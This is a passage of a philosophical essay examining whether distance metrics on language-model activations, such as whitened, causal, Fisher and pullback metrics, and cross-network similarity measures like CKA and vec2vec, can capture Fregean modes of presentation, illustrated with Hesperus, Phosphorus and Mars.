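Adding "Jupiter" makes "Mars" the nearest neighbour of "Hesperus", while adding "Saturn" instead makes "Phosphorus" the nearest. The network is the same in all three rows. If this distance carried sense, a researcher could change the network's mode of presentation of Venus by adding a sentence about Saturn to a test set. Using the network's own training data to define the distance would be less arbitrary, but the distance between two names for Venus would still depend on how often unrelated subjects appeared in that data.

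Cain treats whitening as a choice that fixes the metric, which seems right. Whitening is a useful convention for comparing measurements, and the distance it gives is defined for a network and a data set together.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use the meanings of words to choose a distance between activations. They note that training depends only on output probabilities, which don't determine an inner product, and conclude that choosing one requires a further principle. Their principle is that the directions for *causally separable* concepts should be perpendicular, and they call an inner product that meets this condition a *causal inner product*. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi"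 and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable.

To find one, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable concept. If γ(y) is the readout vector for word y, this leads to the inner product

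$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$$

for differences between readout vectors, where the covariance counts every word in the vocabulary equally. This is whitening again, applied to the readout weights rather than to the activations.

Activations change in the opposite way to readout weights, so the corresponding matrix for them is G = Cov(γ), without the inverse. The squared distance between two activations that differ by v is the variance of γ(y)·v over the vocabulary, so two activations are far apart if moving from one to the other changes the logits of different words by very different amounts. This distance depends on the readout and can be computed without a sample of texts.

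But requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular doesn't determine the distance. Making d concepts perpendicular imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d numbers free. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for doing so. The free numbers include the stretch in the H, P, M example. If the two units stood for separable concepts, both I and diag(4, ¼) would make those concepts perpendicular, but "Hesperus" is nearest to "Mars" under I and to "Phosphorus" under diag(4, ¼).

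Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They argue that perpendicular directions are poor evidence for anything after whitening. They repeated experiments from this line of work with categories that should not have given the same result. One category combined unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Others were emotions, where joy and sadness ought to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories were nearly perpendicular, as the real ones had been, and words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis instead of lying on its negative side. A readout matrix with random, untrained weights gave the same pattern.

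There are two reasons for this. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. The equal distances among H, P and M are a small case of the same effect. Real models have far more words than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.02 when d is 2,000.

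The objection removes most of the evidence that the whitened geometry reflects what the model has learned, though it doesn't refute the definition of a causal inner product, which requires separable concepts to be perpendicular but allows others to be too. The objection also makes this geometry less attractive for a theory of sense, because a distance that puts joy as far from sadness as from a random word seems to lose part of how each is presented. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) agree that such results weaken the claims about perpendicular concepts, and add that the theory behind the causal inner product applies only to a model's last layer.

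Researchers still use the causal inner product, sometimes with this objection in mind. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models. They accept that whitening in many dimensions can alone produce near-perpendicular directions, so they examine the pairs of contrast directions that are not perpendicular. These deviations from perpendicularity follow known relationships between languages, which random vectors would not explain. This is good evidence that the readout weights contain information about related languages. It would support the causal inner product in particular only if the pattern were clearer under that inner product than under others.

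Some work that starts from this inner product may not need a distance. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses the coordinates in which the causal inner product is Euclidean. It treats a concept such as "bird" as the region where several attributes hold, and each attribute holds on one side of a flat boundary. But any invertible linear map, applied to both the points and the boundaries, keeps each point on the same side of each boundary.

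Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, replace the causal inner product with one for internal activations. They look for a set of directions, called atoms, such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix B, their inner product uses

$$G=c^2(BB^\top)^{-1}$$

where c is a common length for all atoms. In models from four families, the angles between representations centred on a value other than 90 degrees under the Euclidean inner product, and the new one moved the centre back to 90.

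That correction is again weak evidence that G is right, because with one atom per dimension, this G makes any set of independent directions exactly perpendicular, whether or not the model uses them. Hu and colleagues also justify giving every atom the same length by symmetry, since the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary. But atoms could differ in how often they occur or how strongly they affect the output, and either difference would be a reason to give them different lengths. They also assume that any invertible map can be applied to all internal activations, as it can at the last layer. This overlooks the restrictions that RMSNorm imposes.

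### Measuring a difference by its effect on the output

The variance of logit changes has an obvious defect, which is that it counts every word equally. A change in the logit of a word that the model considers almost impossible matters as much as a change in the most likely word. We can instead weight each word by its predicted probability p. If w_y is the readout vector for word y and W has these vectors as its rows, this gives

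$$G=W^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W$$

The squared length of v is then the variance of w_y·v under the model's own predictions. This way of measuring length is the *Fisher metric*, which statisticians use to compare nearby probability distributions. *FishBack* (2026) explains that moving an activation by a small v changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about half of vᵀGv. The statistician Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to scale, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same when we split outcomes into finer ones in fixed proportions.

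*Curved Inference* (2025) uses the simpler formula G = UᵀU, where U is the readout matrix, which sums the squared changes in all the logits. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so UᵀU can assign a large distance to two activations with identical predictions. The Fisher metric and the causal inner product avoid this by subtracting the average change.

The three researchers who proposed the causal inner product have since worked with Todd Nief on information geometry, the study of distances between probability distributions. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that logit differences are not enough, because a steering vector can keep the difference between two words fixed while other logits change both words' probabilities. It proposes dual steering, which changes one concept while changing the output distribution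 as little as possible. In tests on a language model and an image–text model, dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less than ordinary vector addition did. The method minimises a divergence between outputs, and the tests also measured changes in outputs, so the results support the metric as a guide to behaviour but are little evidence about whether it captures anything else.

Information geometry also has more than one kind of straight line. In one experiment, Park, Nief and colleagues moved between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway along the ordinary straight line, the model favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. Halfway along a second line, which was straight in the average readout vector rather than in the activation, it gave a mixture of black dogs and white dogs. So even if we judge by outputs, which state lies between two others depends on which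 kind of line we choose.

### Path lengths survive bending

In an earlier layer, an activation affects the output through all the layers after it. Let J be the matrix of slopes of those layers, so that a small arrow v in the earlier layer becomes Jv just before the readout. If H is the Fisher metric there, the squared length of v is (Jv)ᵀH(Jv), which gives

$$G=J^\top HJ$$

This is the *pullback* of the output metric. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses it to study middle layers of language models.

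J and p vary from place to place, so G does too, and a single formula no longer gives the distance between distant points. Instead, we draw a path x(t) between them, measure each small step with the local G, and add up the steps:

$$\text{length}=\int\sqrt{\dot x(t)^\top G(x(t))\,\dot x(t)}\;dt$$

where ẋ is the direction and speed of travel. The distance between two activations is the length of the shortest path.

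This distance stays the same under any smooth reparameterization f. If f moves the activations and the later layers undo it, the slopes of the later layers change from J to JF⁻¹, where F contains the slopes of f. A small step v becomes Fv. Since JF⁻¹Fv = Jv, every step keeps its length, and so does every path. A path's length is that of the corresponding path in the outputs, which the reparameterization doesn't change.

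For example, we can measure the length of a path in the H, P, M network by the total change in the output x + y along it. The distances from H to M and from H to P are then 2 and 3. If we bend the plane by moving each point (x, y) to (x, y + x²), M moves to (2, 4), while H and P stay where they are. The straight-line distance from H to M grows from 2 to about 4.47, so P becomes the nearer point to H. But the readout must change to x + y − x² to undo the bend, so the output still rises from 0 to 2 on the way from H to M, and the path distance is still 2.

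To apply the Fisher metric, suppose the output is the log-odds of one word against another. The distances are then about 0.87 from H to M, 1.13 from H to P and only 0.27 from M to P. M and P are close because the network gives the first word a probability of 88% at M and 95% at P. These distances also stay the same under the stretch and the bend.

### States with the same output

The readout (1, 1) gives 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, −1). The output is constant along the straight path between these points, so the path has zero length and the distance between them is zero. The same is true for any two points on the line x + y = 0. Strictly, G is then not a metric, because it assigns zero length to some nonzero vectors. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) notes that the pullback is a true metric only in directions where every small change alters the readout's output. *Latent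 Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this a condition of its theory.

A language model has tens of thousands of readout vectors, so its last layer usually meets the condition in principle, but Park, Nief and colleagues often found directions with almost no length. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", G comes almost entirely from the difference between those two words' readout vectors, and the direction from "father" to "mother" has almost no length. The researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G so that they can still compute their steering vectors, but this brings back a Euclidean term that doesn't follow the transformation rule.

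The Fisher metric merges states that lead to nearly the same output, which is a serious problem for a theory of sense. After "Hesperus is another name for the planet" and "Phosphorus is another name for the planet", a good model gives "Venus" a very high probability. The Fisher distance between the two final states is then close to zero, even if the model reached them through different presentations of Venus. Like the KL divergence, the metric also gives little weight to a model's second choices when its first choice is nearly certain, although a difference in presentation might show up in them.

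Using more outputs would help. The readouts (1, 1) and (1, −1) together determine an activation's position, and if we add up the squared changes in both, we get

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

which is Euclidean distance apart from its scale. In a language model, the activation for "Hesperus" can affect many later words as well as the next one, so we could measure its effect on a range of possible continuations. But then someone has to choose the continuations and decide how much each should count.

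A distance built from outputs is defined by what the network would predict, so it can't serve as a standard for sameness of sense that is independent of what a thinker believes or doubts. It may still be useful because it summarises many predictions in one number, but it wouldn't explain them.

Another problem is that shortest paths can run through activations that the network never produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares three geometries for choosing a path between activations: a flat one, one pulled back from the outputs, and one based on the activations that naturally occur. The third avoids activations that never occur but, like whitening, depends on a sample of inputs.

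### Distances that separate training runs share

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that data can determine a pullback distance even when they don't determine the activations. They study models that generate data, such as images, from a few hidden quantities through a network called a decoder. The data can't distinguish such a model from one whose hidden points have been twisted, as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) were. They measure a path between hidden points by the length of the corresponding path among the images. The twisted and untwisted models generate the same images from corresponding points, so this length is the same in both.

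The proof assumes that the decoder is smooth, that different hidden points always produce different images, that every small change in the hidden quantities changes the image, and that all the decoders being compared can produce the same set of images. Under these assumptions, models that fit the data equally well agree on shortest-path distances, angles and volumes. They are guaranteed to agree on Euclidean distances only if the decoder's images form a surface with no curvature.

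To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Shortest-path distances varied less across models than Euclidean distances did, for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces. Their significance test uses the claim they want to support as its null hypothesis, so the p-value of 1.00 isn't evidence for that claim, but the t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33 show a clear difference. The model of faces didn't guarantee that different hidden points give different images, which the proof requires, so the method may work somewhat beyond the cases the proof covers.

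The result requires a choice of distance between images. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the answer, but reply that most data come with units of measurement. Words have no such units, but a language model's outputs are probabilities, for which the Fisher metric is a natural choice. At the last layer, two language models that assign the same probabilities would agree on Fisher distances if they met the diversity condition and their activations were varied enough. Earlier layers are harder because later layers can discard differences between states, which breaks the assumption that different states have different effects.

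| Distance | Matrix G for activations | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, at hidden units or keys | I | one version of the weights |
| Euclidean, in a residual stream with RMSNorm | I | the network |
| Whitened | Σ⁻¹ | the network and a data set |
| Causal inner product | Cov(γ) | the network, with d free numbers set by the analyst |
| Atomic inner product | c²(BBᵀ)⁻¹ | the network, a data set and the analyst's method of finding atoms |
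| Fisher, last layer | Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W | the network's function |
| Fisher, earlier layer | JᵀHJ | the network, the rest of the prompt and the choice of outputs |
| Pullback from images | JᵀJ, for Euclidean distance between images | the decoder and the analyst's distance between images |

The rest of the prompt matters in earlier layers because the effect of one word's activation depends on the other words.

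Only two rows give distances that require neither a data set nor a decision by the analyst and are not tied to one version of the weights. The Fisher distance at the last layer has the better claim to be privileged, but it gives no information beyond the network's predictions and can merge states that a theory of sense needs to separate. Euclidean distance in the residual stream separates every pair of different states, but we lack evidence that equal distances make an equal difference to the rest of the network. We can check this with the pullback metric, because if they did, JᵀHJ would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

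## Can two networks share a mode of presentation?

If senses are public, as Frege held, two people can think of Venus in the same way. A geometric account of sense then needs a test for when activations in two networks present Venus in the same way. The networks may differ in size and their units need not correspond, so the test can only compare how states are arranged within each network.

This makes the mode of presentation of Venus depend on other states, which raises an old problem. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, describes the problem for theories on which a concept's content comes from the inferences people draw with it. If every inference counts, each concept depends on the whole network of concepts, and two people with different beliefs may share none of them. If only some inferences count, theorists have to find a set that most people share and that still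 distinguishes the concept from others. Shea thinks they have had little success, except perhaps with logical words. A theory based on distances likewise has to count either all distances or only some.

### What three common measures ignore

Researchers usually give two networks the same inputs and compute a score for how similarly the networks arrange them.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums are as correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations across pairs.

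*Linear CKA*, the score that compares inner products, has a simple formula. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row for each input and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

*Neighbour agreement* is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over inputs.

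The H, P, M example shows how much the choice matters. The last column compares the three activations before and after the stretch.

| Measure | What it ignores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | the axes, the origin, and how much the activations vary in each direction | 1 |
| Linear CKA | the axes, the origin and overall scale, and nearly everything in directions with little variation | 0.68 |
| Neighbour agreement, k = 1 | how near the neighbours are, and how everything farther away is arranged | 0.67 |

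CCA's perfect score means very little, because CCA would also give a perfect score to any other pair of triangles.

### Small sets of states have no affine shape

An affine map x ↦ Ax + t in d dimensions has d² + d free parameters, which is also the number of coordinates in a set of d + 1 points. We can therefore map any d + 1 points in general position to any other d + 1 such points. To find the map, let the columns of a matrix B be the vectors from the first point to each of the others, and let the columns of C be the corresponding vectors for the target points. Then A = CB⁻¹, and we choose t so that the map sends the first point to its target.

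In the plane, this works for any three points that don't lie on one line. The map

$$(x,y)\mapsto\left(\tfrac23y,\ \tfrac32x\right)$$

leaves "Hesperus" at (0, 0) and makes "Phosphorus" at (0, 3) and "Mars" at (2, 0) change places. Suppose a second network puts "Phosphorus" where the first puts "Mars", and "Mars" where the first puts "Phosphorus". If affine maps are mere redescriptions, the two networks have the same geometry for these three names.

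Affine geometry can distinguish networks only when we add more points. If the first network puts "Jupiter" at (4, 0), "Mars" lies halfway between "Hesperus" and "Jupiter", and every affine map preserves that relation. In general, n points have d(n − d − 1) independent affine invariants once n is greater than d + 1. In a layer with 4,096 units, any 4,097 activations in general position have no affine invariants. Similarity transformations are much stricter, since they preserve two independent ratios of distances among just three points.

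Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a closely related result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activations are linearly independent, any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the activations are. This is the counting argument with the origin held fixed, which lowers the number of freely movable points from d + 1 to d. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are training images, so such a measure would need more examples than the network was trained on.

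A linear map fitted to a few hundred states in a layer with thousands of units will nearly always fit them exactly, even if the networks have nothing in common. The map is evidence of agreement only if it also works for states left out of the fit.

Two models with equal output probabilities can be guaranteed to have linearly related last layers, but we can learn almost nothing about a handful of planet names from such a relation. If two networks shared a mode of presentation whenever an affine map related them, the comparison would have to include thousands of other states. How someone thinks of Venus would then depend on how they think of spoons, taxes and nearly everything else, which is the holism that Shea describes.

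Kornblith and colleagues prefer similarity measures that are invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling. One reason is that stretching the activations changes how gradient descent learns, while rotating them doesn't change the distribution of training runs, given the usual random starting weights. They also observe that the activations of separately trained networks vary most in similar directions, which makes the distances between inputs similar too. Those distances are therefore a reasonable candidate for something public. But networks trained on the same photographs could share many things that have nothing to do with how they present what the photographs show.

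### Do better models agree more?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that larger and more capable models have more similar representations, even when one model processes images and the other text.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain the idealised argument behind the hypothesis. Suppose that the world is a series of events, and that pictures, words and sounds each record these events one to one. How often two events occur together is then the same in every kind of data. We can measure this by

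$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance would explain. Some common training methods push the inner product of two activations towards this number. With unlimited data and large enough networks, all the networks would have the same inner products, so their activations would differ only by a rotation.

If this argument worked, it would be a good reason to choose rotations as the transformation group for shared content. But Ramidi and Scharp object that many texts and images don't record observations. The one-to-one assumption is also especially unhelpful for a theory of sense, because it means no event could have two descriptions in the same language.

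The evidence for convergence has since become weaker. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned:

- **Width.** In a very wide layer, unrelated points tend to be nearly the same distance apart, so any two sets of them look alike. The CKA score that we should expect by chance therefore rises with the number of units divided by the number of inputs. Neighbour agreement has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for n inputs, however wide the layer is. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.
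- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match tends to be higher even if all the matches are accidental.

To correct for width, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which picture and compute the score again. They repeat this many times and find a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed, usually 5% of the time. If the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

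$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

so a perfect match still scores 1 and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. To correct for depth as well, they repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers after every shuffle.

They then repeated the 2024 comparison with 1,024 pictures and their captions, using 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour agreement it stayed near 0.85. Models that process video gave a similar result.

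After calibration, the remaining agreement between networks is in which items are neighbours, not in how far apart they are. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

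These results fit better with a theory on which sense depends on neighbours than with one on which it depends on ratios of distances. But a picture and its caption usually have the same subject, so two models could both place Venus near Jupiter and far from teapots because they group subjects in the same way, without sharing a mode of presentation of Venus. Partial agreement also raises the transitivity problem again.

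The study compares vision models with language models, so it doesn't show that two language models have different distances. Separate training runs of one small language model, for example, matched fairly well after only a rotation, a shift and a change of scale.

### Choosing the states to compare

Every measure needs a list of states to compare, and choosing a transformation group doesn't determine that list. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the list matters in a case where they had an independent standard. Their standard was the plane on which phoneticians can place vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. For fifteen languages, they measured how well the arrangement of vowels in 27 representations of speech matched the arrangement on this plane.

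They measured how much better trained speech and audio models did than simple descriptions of the sound's frequencies. This advantage was 0.0545 with all 28 of their English vowel categories. When they repeatedly chose five of those categories at random, the advantages from two such choices differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the advantage with all 28. The number of categories hardly mattered, since going from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only 0.005.

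Changing the measure had less effect. CKA, Procrustes distance and a correlation of distances ranked the 27 representations in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. But much of this agreement came from the gap between trained models and deliberately weak controls. Without the controls, the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.91. With only five categories, the rankings of the remaining representations differed greatly between two random choices of vowels, with an average correlation of 0.31.

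The experiment on which vowels to include used only English, and vowels may be an unusual case. But a theory of sense is likely to have the same difficulty, because only a few states seem directly relevant to how someone thinks of Venus. One researcher might compare "Hesperus" with the names of other planets, and another with words for times of day. They could use the same measure and transformation group and still disagree about whether two networks share a mode of presentation. Including every state would avoid the choice but would make the theory holistic.

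### Points that can change places

When two networks receive the same inputs, as Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks did, the inputs determine which activation in one corresponds to which in the other. Two people's states come with no such pairing, so if content consists of relations alone, those relations have to be enough to match the states.

Distances aren't enough to identify every point in a symmetric figure. Suppose "Hesperus" is at (0, 1), "Phosphorus" at (0, −1), "Mars" at (2, 0) and "Jupiter" at (4, 0). Reflecting the plane in the horizontal axis swaps "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", leaves the other two in place, and preserves every distance. If we erase the labels and keep only the distances, we can still identify "Mars" and "Jupiter", but we can't tell which of the other two points was "Hesperus". A square is more ambiguous, because eight rearrangements of its corners preserve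 the distances, counting the one that leaves them all in place. If all the points are equally far apart, as H, P and M are after whitening, every rearrangement preserves the distances.

This problem also arises within a single network. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same pattern of relations to everything else in the figure. If a mode of presentation were just a place in that pattern, both names would present Venus in the same way. Yet the readout (0, 1) gives 1 for "Hesperus" and −1 for "Phosphorus", so the network could treat them differently. Something besides the distances, such as an input or a readout, has to distinguish the two points.

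Even though trained networks are probably never exactly symmetric, the best match between two of them could still be the wrong one. Two networks never match exactly, and exchanging two points might change the distances by less than the networks already differ.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world: the pattern of its relations, but not what those relations are. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

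Suppose we pair a network's activations for "Hesperus", "Phosphorus" and "Mars" with a teapot, a bicycle and a lamp. We can define a relation among these objects by copying the distances between the activations, so that the teapot and the bicycle are "3 apart" and the teapot and the lamp are "2 apart". The objects then have the same structure as the activations. So if a network represented whatever shares its structure under some relation or other, these activations would represent the teapot, the bicycle and the lamp just as well as any planet.

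In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) mentions Newman as an early source of this worry and agrees that such correspondences are too easy to find to be enough for representation. Shea likewise calls the existence of some matching structure an "extremely undemanding" condition on content.

The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. If only physical distance counts, for example, the teapot, bicycle and lamp probably won't match. We can easily impose this restriction on two networks by deciding to compare Euclidean distances before we look at the activations. Whether the distances match is then an empirical question. The problem returns if a researcher can choose any reversible map after seeing both networks, or use any affine map on a small set of states.

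Even a correspondence that survives this restriction may not concern the world. Williams discusses language models whose states for colour words have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours. This might be a coincidence, or the states might correspond to patterns in text that correspond to the colours. If the patterns in text explain the model's behaviour, the correspondence with colours adds nothing to the explanation.

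### Matching without labels

The symmetric figure shows that distances may fail to determine a match, but in practice they often nearly determine one. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match images with words using only the distances within each model. For each class, such as cats or ships, they averaged a vision model's activations for pictures and a language model's activations for descriptions. Then they searched for the pairing of these averages that made the two models' tables of distances most alike.

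Ten classes can be paired with ten words in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all. Most vision models did better than chance, which is 10%. One family of models, DINOv2, reached 80% accuracy on one set of pictures and 100% on another, with a different language model for each. In a harder test, an algorithm grouped unlabelled pictures into clusters, and Schnaus and colleagues matched the clusters with the ten words. The best pair of models classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly.

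A fairly good match was not enough to pair the classes correctly. In one comparison, random pairings had an average mismatch of 1.81 and the best possible pairing had 0.32. A standard search method reduced the mismatch to 0.55, about 85% of the way from random to best, but paired only 38% of the classes correctly, while the best pairing got all of them right. So distances can identify the classes even though some quite different pairings fit nearly as well, which is a milder form of the problem with symmetric figures. Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as a source of ambiguity.

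Accuracy also fell with larger sets of classes. For these sets, Schnaus and colleagues first used the correct pairings to choose classes that were arranged similarly in the two models, then tried to match them without the pairings. This shows that some sets can be matched this way, but not that a random set of forty classes would work.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between models that turn a whole passage of text into a single list of numbers, known as a text embedding. Their method, vec2vec, never sees the same passage in both models. It trains a translator on one million passages from each model, and the two sets don't overlap. The training has several goals:

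- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding to the other model and back should return the original.
- The inner products between embeddings should survive the translation.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues checked whether a translated embedding was closer to the same passage's real embedding than to 8,191 others. For pairs of models built on different networks, the real one was the closest 82% to 100% of the time. Methods for matching the two sets of embeddings directly did no better than chance on these pairs, even though the sets now contained the same passages.

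The results were much worse for unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues had trained the translators on search questions and Wikipedia answers, and on medical records accuracy for the same pairs of models ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. They also had to train each translator several times and keep the best one, because training was unstable.

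A high average cosine can be misleading. On the medical records, the cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one averaged 0.82 for one pair of models, but the translation identified the correct record only 1% of the time. The translated embeddings were in roughly the right region of the space, but a theory of sense needs finer agreement, since two ways of thinking about Venus could easily lie in the same region.

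*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded the accuracy of vec2vec with a much simpler method and about 60,000 embeddings instead of two million. Dar groups each model's embeddings into clusters, computes the cosines between cluster centres, and pairs the clusters across models so that these cosines agree best. The paired clusters serve as landmarks for a rough first match. Dar fits a rotation to this match, then improves the fit by repeatedly matching nearest neighbours. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is linear but not exactly a rotation.

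Dar's result suggests that these models share more than neighbourhoods, because a nearly rigid map can carry one space onto the other. This is compatible with the weaker agreement between vision and language models. Text-embedding models all process text, and their designers want passages with similar meanings to have similar embeddings, so it would be less surprising for them to share angles than for two networks that weren't trained with that goal.

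Blind matching therefore partly answers the problem of symmetry, since real activations can be irregular enough for their relations to single out most of the points. It is a weaker answer to Newman's objection, because Schnaus and colleagues supplied the ten correct class names, and Jha and colleagues knew that both models had processed English text. Both teams then used the relations to select a pairing from a limited set of candidates. The relations alone didn't establish that a state represents a cat and not a teapot.

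Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between models can't determine what either of them represents. A state that responds to dogs also responds to a certain pattern of light, and perhaps to a horse seen in the dark. If a second model has a matching state, it probably responds to all of these too, so the match gives no reason to think the states represent dogs rather than one of the alternatives.

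### Relations that the network uses

Ramidi and Scharp argue that an embedding carries meaning only through its relations to other embeddings. Training the same model twice from different random starts gives "cat" a different direction each time, but its relations to the other words stay roughly the same.

Their best example for a theory of sense is "dragon". There are no dragons, so a shared referent can't explain agreement about the word. Yet the English word lies near "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word lies near "serpente" and "monstro". Frege thought a name could have a sense without a reference, and a shared place among other words is a plausible candidate for what such names have in common.

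But Ramidi and Scharp don't think that relations alone fix meaning. They explain the shared structure by its causes. Things that occur together in human experience cause people to use certain words together and to take certain pictures. On their account, a representation has its meaning only if it comes from this process in the right way. This gives them an answer to Newman, because the teapot, bicycle and lamp played no part in producing the activations. But the answer relies on causes as well as geometry.

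They also infer too much from linear alignment. They treat the success of a simple linear map as a sign that two spaces have nearly the same internal relations, and describe such maps as rotating, scaling or shifting the vectors. But linear maps can also stretch a space unevenly, so even a good linear fit on new data doesn't show that two networks have the same neighbours or angles between vectors.

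*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) connects the choice of transformation to what a later process can compute from the activations. If the process can compute any function of an activation, it loses no information under an invertible change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one. If it can compute only linear functions, it may lose information after a nonlinear change but not after an invertible linear one. Two representations can therefore be equivalent for a flexible process and different for a more limited one.

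Almudévar and Ortega also show that two representations can be equally useful for a task without containing the same information about the input. One network might keep a planet's colour and another its position in the sky, and either could be enough to name the planet. Agreement on the name wouldn't show that the networks present the planet in the same way.

A researcher can choose any reader for an experiment, but a network already has one in its later layers. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea argues that a relation between two internal states represents something only if later processing is sensitive to that relation. One of his examples is the honeybee's dance, which has more waggles when the nectar is farther away, so similar dances stand for similar distances. The similarity between dances is useful to the system, but it has no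 content of its own because the other bees respond to one dance at a time and never compare two.

Each place cell in a rat's brain, by contrast, is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat plans a route, its brain can run through chains of these cells and choose the shortest chain that leads to the goal. Because the relation between two cells affects what the rat does, Shea thinks this relation can represent that two places are close together.

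The distance between the activations for "Hesperus" and "Mars" may be more like the similarity between two dances. If a network processes activations one at a time and never compares them, similar activations can still lead to similar outputs, but the distance between them has no separate effect. Shea's condition concerns what a relation represents, and a Fregean could say that a relation may help to individuate a sense without representing anything. But the relation would still have to affect what the thinker infers or does, because senses are meant to explain differences in inference and action.

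Attention uses a relation between two states, the product of a query and a key. Two networks can compute all the same products even if "Hesperus" has a different nearest neighbour among the keys in each. Neither network compares one key with another, so by Shea's standard they share the relation that could have content and differ only in one that neither uses.

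## Do two names for one thing come apart in activation space?

A language model almost never produces exactly the same activation for two different names, so a distance between the activations for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" doesn't by itself show that the names differ in sense. The distance could come from their spelling, from one name being much more common than the other, or from the texts they appear in, since "Phosphorus" mostly turns up in texts about chemistry and "Hesperus" in texts about myths and planets. "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" probably have slightly different activations too, but few people would say that they present the novelist in different ways.

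A difference of sense should also affect what the model accepts or infers, but some differences between activations don't. *Slot Machines* (2026) gave a model a list of people and their traits, such as "Alice is warm". Its results suggested that a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations, could recover Alice's trait from the activations for the next person, Bob. But when the experimenters replaced Bob's activations with ones from a prompt that gave Alice a different trait, the model's report of whether that trait was present hardly changed. Replacing Alice's activations did change it. The model apparently didn't use the information about Alice in Bob's activations to answer this question.

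### Belief reports

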